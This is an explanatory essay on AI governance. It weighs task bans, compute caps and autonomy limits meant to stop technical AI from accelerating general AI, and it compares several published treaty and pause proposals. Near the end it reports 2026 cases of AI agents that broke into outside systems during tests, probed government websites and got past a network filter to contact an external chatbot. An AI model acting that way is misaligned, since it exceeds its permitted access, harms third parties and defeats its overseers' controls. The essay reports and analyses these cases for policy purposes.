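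A phase could also do harm even if it delayed general AI from year ten to year thirteen. Researchers might lose so much help from language models that they got less done in thirteen years than they would have in ten. Or their most important questions might concern powerful systems with human models, which nobody would be allowed to build until the phase ended. If developers then took six months to add human models, researchers would have only that long to answer those questions. And if thirteen years of better chips and algorithms had let hundreds of groups build general AI, researchers would also have to get all of them to use the answers.

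## Could rules keep the science and limit the speed-up?

A human-model-free phase would restrict what AI systems learn about people. How much it speeds up general AI depends more on which problems those systems work on, and governments could regulate that too. They might let technical AI design medicines and fusion reactors but bar it from working on the training methods and chips that general AI needs.

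### Differential technological development

In 2002 Bostrom argued that a ban on a commercially valuable technology will probably be broken, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Under this approach, vaccines and germ sensors, for example, would come before new biological weapons.

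*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have delayed some kinds of nuclear technology for a long time without any law against them.

Nielsen's bigger worry is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A defensive missile shield also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Bostrom himself once listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, and wonders whether people call a technology protective simply because it addresses the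 danger they are discussing at the time.

He recommends that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds repeatedly judge each line of work. Those evaluating technical AI work would have to compare how much a task helps protect people with how much it helps build general AI. Judgments could change with the length of the phase, since fusion research would hardly affect AI within five years, but fusion might power its data centres within thirty.

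### Four kinds of rule

Governments could restrict the tasks, the research, the computing power or the independence of technical AI.

| Rule | What it would stop | What it would leave open | How inspectors could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved scientific tasks only | Direct work on training methods and chips | Scientific results that also help AI, and profits that pay for it | Compare the system's training data and requests with the approved list |
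| No AI work on AI algorithms or chips | The software loop, and AI's part in chip design | Human research, power stations, general mathematics | Interviews, whistleblowers, training methods nobody can account for |
| A cap on training compute | The largest training runs | Better algorithms, better chips, small specialist systems | Track chips and electricity use, visit data centres |
| Limits on autonomy | Agents that run long research projects alone | Searches that people start and supervise | Read activity logs, test how easily someone could make the system act alone |

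A list of approved tasks is easiest to enforce on narrow systems. A network trained only on protein sequences can't redesign a chip, so inspectors could check it once. A broad STEM AI could work on both proteins and chips, so inspectors would have to read its requests for as long as it ran. They would also have to recognise disguised requests, since an engineer can present neural network training as an abstract problem about minimising a function with a billion variables.

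The ban on using AI to work on algorithms or chips addresses the speed-up most directly, but it is the hardest to check. A search for a better algorithm may need only a few chips, and its result may be a page of code that a person could claim to have written.

Inspectors can check a compute cap more easily because the largest training runs need thousands of chips. A cap also limits some of what technical AI can contribute. If a new routine does the same operations in less time, a company reaches the cap sooner and more cheaply, but it can't train a bigger model. If a new method lets a model learn as much from half the operations, the company can build a better model under the same cap. A cap therefore limits the gains from AlphaEvolve's faster kernels more than it would limit the gains from a successor to the transformer. It could also leave an overhang, and *We're Not Ready* warns of extraordinarily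 fast progress once such a ban ended.

Whether limits on autonomy work depends on what people can do with a system after inspectors approve it. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a program that answers one question at a time becomes a simple agent when a second program keeps sending it questions and carrying out the answers.

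### Faster multiplication and protein structures

Suppose climate scientists ask for a system like AlphaTensor to speed up their matrix multiplication, and it finds a routine that is 15% faster. If their climate model spends 10% of its time multiplying matrices, it runs about 1.3% faster. AI training, which we assumed earlier spends 80% of its time on this, would run about 12% faster with the same routine. AI companies would therefore get roughly nine times as large a speed-up from the climate project as the climate scientists would.

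A board that approves scientific tasks would probably allow the project. A ban on AI work on AI algorithms would also allow it if the ban covers only work intended to improve AI. If the ban covers anything that would improve AI, the climate scientists lose their routine as well. A compute cap would be unlikely to block a specialist search. A limit on autonomy would be unlikely to block it either, because the system only plays a mathematical game.

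The board could allow the search only for high-precision arithmetic on the climate centre's own chips, since climate models often use high precision and AI training mostly uses lower precision. AlphaTensor's algorithms lost some of their advantage on chips they were not tuned for, which suggests that restricting the chips would help. But AI companies might still adapt the underlying method once the scientists published it.

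Protein-structure prediction is much easier to permit. Its output is a list of atomic positions, and knowing the shape of an enzyme doesn't make a training run faster. Aguirre says AlphaFold used only a hundred-thousandth of the computing operations that went into GPT-4. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, a common outside estimate, AlphaFold would have used about 2 × 10^20, far below any seriously proposed cap. AI companies could still borrow ideas from AlphaFold's network design, but that would help them much less directly than a faster multiplication routine.

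Biological AI systems pose a risk separate from speeding up AI. Aguirre would give an expert virology system extra scrutiny even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own, because it might help someone make a weapon. So a regulator concerned only with how fast AI advances might approve dangerous biological work.

### What the published proposals allow

Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them or stays under guaranteed human control. His rules become stricter as a system gains more of these properties. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gives AlphaFold one point out of three, for intelligence, in its summary of the scheme. That puts AlphaFold in Risk Tier 1, where developers need no permission to train a system.

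By the same count, AlphaTensor would probably also score one point, although it is much more directly relevant to AI development. Regulators could fix this by giving extra scrutiny to systems that design AI algorithms, as Aguirre's exception does for virology.

A broad STEM AI would face stricter rules. Aguirre rates MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. If a STEM AI had the same two strengths, its developer would have to register it before training and pass independent safety audits before releasing it. Leaving out human models would not by itself move the AI to a lower tier.

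Aguirre also proposes hard caps of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a system. His accounting is broader than most because it includes every computation that could have affected a model's output, including those that produced its training data, up to the point where a person made a significant change. Read literally, that includes an AI search that discovered the training method. But a search the size of the earlier neural network design example, 1.2 × 10^23 operations, would use only about 0.01% of the training allowance.

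Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously, but his main provisions do not forbid people from using a narrow tool to improve a different system. He does expect regulators to lower the caps as algorithms get better. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^27 must fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. If technical AI doubled the pace of that progress, the cap would have to fall that far in about three years.

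One of the chip features he describes, "attested training", could help enforce a human-model-free phase directly. The chip produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model. A developer could use this to prove that a system had trained only on protein sequences. The proof would not show what a system trained on broader data had inferred about people.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes much stricter rules. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent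 of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. A group with 16 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about five years to do 10^24 operations. If research made training three times as efficient each year, after four years the group could train an equally capable model in about three weeks, with no inspector watching. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective.

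They expect much of the forbidden research to be detectable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also compare the methods used in monitored training runs with a list of approved ones, and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of a breach. This comparison could catch an algorithm discovered by technical AI when a company tried to use it, even if nobody had noticed the search for it.

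Narrow, useful systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The research ban does not obviously distinguish between a human who improves a training method and an AI system that does so. But Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can do a large part of AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Starting that early had become harder by August 2026, when AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself.

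*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar aim. Each country would agree not to develop superintelligence by any means and to prevent others from doing so on its territory. The preamble is meant to preserve the benefits of AI that stays "well clear" of superintelligence, and the notes compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A routine that helps climate science and AI training equally is a difficult case for such a treaty, because it isn't clear how far from superintelligence AI must stay to be "well clear" of it.

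*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, has the most direct rule on this subject, "No AIs improving AIs". One critic argued that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter, and would add little to the plan's other safety conditions. *A Narrow Path*'s team replied that the rule is narrower than it sounds. It applies to "found systems", meaning software produced by training or a similar search, and not to ordinary handwritten programs. AlphaTensor is a found system, so the rule could bar using it to improve another network's training. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a person studied AlphaTensor's method and wrote it out by hand.

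*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. The proposal allows it to model humans, and it probably would, since judging a claim in a newspaper involves asking why somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually help people build superintelligence safely. Helping to build superintelligence is AI research, which a human-model-free phase with strict task rules would forbid.

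### Stopping one kind of research and allowing another

These proposals differ most in how much research they would stop. Carlsmith thinks a good system of restraint has to stop dangerous work, allow safety research and harmless uses, and approve further development once it is safe. A government that stopped everything would also stop the alignment research that the delay was meant to allow. He thinks this research should include automated researchers, which need advanced models and a lot of computing power. A rival could suspect that the government was also using these models and computers for forbidden work.

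He is fairly optimistic about rules within one country. An AI company could show its evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, much as an aircraft maker does, without giving its designs to competitors. Governments already ban some chemical and biological weapons research, and he expects a serious ban on AI research to deter most people too.

Between rivals such as the United States and China, the same procedure could leak secrets. Suppose an American company asks an international body to approve its next model. The evidence may reveal its best algorithms, and some of the inspectors may work for China. If those algorithms reach a secret project, it catches up faster and the halt can't last as long. Carlsmith considers sharing everything openly, which he expects governments to resist, and approving nothing, which he thinks is bad policy. A check for human models would have the same problem,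 because an inspector who can look inside a technical system can learn how it works.

Secret algorithm research is also much harder to find than a data centre. Carlsmith compares it with biological weapons. The treaty against them had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years. To be confident that nobody was improving AI algorithms, governments might need surveillance that he finds much more frightening than monitoring chips.

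But rivals may have less reason to cheat than people often assume. Carlsmith imagines that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so you may prefer to go slowly even without a treaty. Shah's condition that the world must coordinate would then be easier to meet, though it would still fail if one leader thought the risk was close to zero.

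Carlsmith also warns against requiring near-certain safety before lifting a restriction. Waiting leaves civilisation exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, in addition to the deaths from ageing and disease that Bostrom counts. Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Technical AI that made pandemics less likely would make waiting less harmful.

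### Companies that stopped on their own

A single company can stop without any of these arrangements. Carlsmith distinguishes a company that uses up its lead to spend more time on safety from one that drops out and accepts falling behind. Dropping out leaves the other companies racing, and a lead may not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if the whole United States paused, it might have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

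OpenAI and Anthropic both tried short, partial halts in the summer of 2026, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at new products for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run restarted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

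In late September OpenAI began a much broader pause, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that OpenAI acted because an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no restart date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

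These halts show that a leading company can stop valuable work quickly when its own systems cause trouble. OpenAI lost little ground to rivals in the August halt, since at the threefold annual rate their algorithms would improve by about 4% in two weeks. The companies were mostly trying to contain their agents better, which takes far less time than solving alignment. They also set the scope of the pauses themselves, and did not separate science from AI research. Under the September pause, a model using laboratory software to look for medicines would have had to stop along with one improving training code.

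Willison quotes a September 2026 proposal that tries to make that separation. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could use it for anything. The frontier would still advance as soon as a rival used the model to build a better one, although the proposal's supporter says that it can't, by definition. The leading company would also have to distinguish an engineer fixing its website from one fixing its training code, and outsiders would need a way to check that it did.
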